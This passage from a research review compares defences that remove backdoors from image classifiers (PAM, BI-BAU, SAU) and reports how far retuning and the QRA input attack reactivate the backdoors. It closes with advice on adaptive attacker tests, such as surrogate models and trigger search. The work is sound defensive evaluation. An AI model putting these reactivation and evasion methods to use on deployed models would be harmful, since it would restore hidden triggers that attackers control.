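|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 1.8 |
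| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 4.9 |

These results are far better than those for ordinary purification, where the mean ASR after retuning was 91.1% in the first of these settings. The table's highest average for a single model is 14.26%, for SSBA on Tiny ImageNet. Min and colleagues report an accuracy loss of around 2%, which is right for CIFAR-10 but too low for the other two datasets.

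A larger step gives more protection and costs more accuracy, as their results for the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 show.

| Step size ρ | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR before retuning (%) | ASR after retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A defender without the trigger can measure accuracy but not ASR. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. Every value in the table up to 0.7 meets this threshold, but ASR after retuning ranges from 33.29% to 2.62% across them, so the defender should choose the largest ρ that meets it. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC, but a real defender wouldn't know which backdoor the model contained.

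Min and colleagues ran their input-level attack, QRA, on five other purification methods but not on PAM. The study that introduced BI-BAU was the first to test QRA on PAM, two years later.

### Unlearning with imitation triggers

BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, treats the clean task, the backdoor and its removal as three tasks that a network learns in turn. Networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and they forget more when the two tasks are similar. The removal task should therefore resemble the backdoor as closely as possible and overlap with the clean task as little as possible.

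The argument uses a linear approximation, in which a small change in the weights changes the output in proportion. If learning the backdoor moved the weights by v, moving them by −v restores the clean model's behaviour on triggered images. Clean images are unaffected as long as v has no effect on them. This condition often fails for backdoors designed to share features with ordinary images, and these backdoors are also the hardest to remove.

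To apply the idea, the defender needs images that the backdoored model assigns to the target label t but a clean model would classify correctly. The defender has no clean model (hence "blind"), so the partly purified model takes its place. The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. For each clean image, the defender uses PGD to find a perturbed version x̃ that maximises −L(f₀(x̃), t) − K(x̃) + P(x̃), where f₀ is the backdoored model. The first term rewards the target label on that model. K is a penalty that is low when the current model still recognises the original object. P rewards moving the features in the direction in which the two models' final-layer weights differ.
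2. The defender trains the current model to give these images their true labels. Two further penalties protect weights that matter for clean images and encourage changes to those that matter for the perturbed ones.

An untargeted version doesn't need the target label. It looks for perturbed images that the backdoored model gets wrong in any way.

#### Results against retuning and QRA

Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested the purified models with both retuning and QRA, keeping QRA's original bound of 16/255. The table divides their ten CIFAR-10 backdoors into a standard group (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA) and an entangled group (Refool, SIG, Narcissus, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch), whose features are harder to separate from those of clean images. In Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the attacker leaves the correct labels on some triggered training images and uses a weaker trigger in training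 than in the attack.

| Defence | Backdoors | Original trigger (%) | After retuning (%) | QRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | Standard | 7.0 | 21.8 | 7.3 |
| PAM | Entangled | 18.8 | 68.6 | 54.2 |
| PAM | All ten | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | Standard | 2.0 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | Entangled | 5.8 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | All ten | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |

PAM resisted QRA well on the standard backdoors but poorly on the entangled ones. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute the poor result to PAM's reliance on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs entangled triggers badly. QRA's success rate against BI-BAU was low in both groups, not far from the 1.5% for exact purification.

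The ranking of the defences varied by dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, QRA reached an ASR of 37.5% after PAM and 7.4% after untargeted BI-BAU. On traffic signs, its mean ASR was nearly zero after PAM but 9.0% after targeted BI-BAU, mostly because that defence had failed to remove the Blended backdoor.

In the traffic-sign results for PAM, retuning restored the Refool backdoor to 91.29%, while QRA reached 0.05% on the same purified model. The backdoor could still be recovered by changing the weights, but QRA could not reactivate it through the input.

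PAM also did much worse against retuning here than in its original evaluation. With 10% of the data poisoned, its ASR on BadNets after retuning was 58.10%, compared with 1.47% in the earlier study. A difference in the retuning sets may be one reason. Zhu, Wei and colleagues state that they added clean images equal to 0.02% of the training data, which is 10 images for CIFAR-10, whereas Min and colleagues used about 1,000. With only 10 clean images, five triggered images would make up a third of the set, a far harsher test. But the 0.02% may be a misprint for 2%.

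#### How strong is the evidence for BI-BAU?

The low QRA figures are less independent of the retuning results than they look. Because QRA imitates a retuned copy of the purified model, it will probably fail wherever retuning does, even if a working perturbation exists. The direct search for a modified trigger doesn't have this weakness, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues didn't run it.

General resistance to small perturbations could also contribute, because BI-BAU trains on changes of up to 25/255, more than QRA allows. In an experiment on four backdoors, the mean QRA success rate was 32.8% after plain adversarial training and 2.1% after the full method, which suggests that general resistance isn't the whole explanation. But most of that gap comes from BadNets, and the means on the other three backdoors were 12.1% and 2.0%.

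As with PAM, the researchers adjusted the settings to the backdoor. They used one learning rate and set of weights for standard backdoors and another for entangled ones, and they varied the balance between removing the backdoor and preserving clean features. A defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't do this, so results may be worse in practice.

Protection also reduced clean accuracy, from 90.3% to 84.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.8% to 36.3% on Tiny ImageNet, about the same as for PAM in this study. An attacker can make this loss larger. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues strengthened Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch by training the model so that the features of triggered images matched those of the target class, the mean QRA success rate after BI-BAU was still only 5.1%, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points. They call these adaptive attacks, although the attacker adapts only the poisoning and leaves the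 later search over inputs unchanged.

The internal measurements don't explain BI-BAU's advantage over SAU. They used a rescaled version of the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) on which a clean model scores about 0.12. Over seven backdoors, the mean was 0.108 for BI-BAU and 0.115 for SAU, both close to the clean score. Retuning raised the mean ASR on the same backdoors to 80% after SAU but only 10% after BI-BAU. Zhu, Liang and Wu had expected their attacks to struggle if a defender reduced both ASR and the BEC, but the SAU results suggest that low values of both are not enough to prevent reactivation.

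### Removing internal directions

Some researchers have tried to defend larger models by removing the directions in their internal features that a backdoor uses. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* takes this approach with models that answer questions about images, but it tests reactivation by retraining the model instead of changing the input. Other inputs might still produce the planted behaviour after one direction is removed.

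### What an input-level test should include

A convincing test needs an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Against query noise, the attacker could submit each image several times and average the scores. Against PAM or BI-BAU, the attacker could train QRA's generator to imitate the original backdoored network, or search directly for a modified trigger. An attacker with a copy of the backdoored network could purify it with the same published defence and use the result as a surrogate.

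Researchers should state the perturbation bound and whether it includes the original trigger. They should also test several bounds, because a defence that trains on perturbations of a certain size may work only up to that size. For BI-BAU, this means testing above 25/255 as well as at 16/255.

The test also needs a clean model given the same defence, to distinguish a surviving backdoor from ordinary adversarial weakness. Reporting clean accuracy would show how much the defence reduces performance on normal images, and reporting the share of attacked images labelled correctly would show whether the model is still usable under attack.
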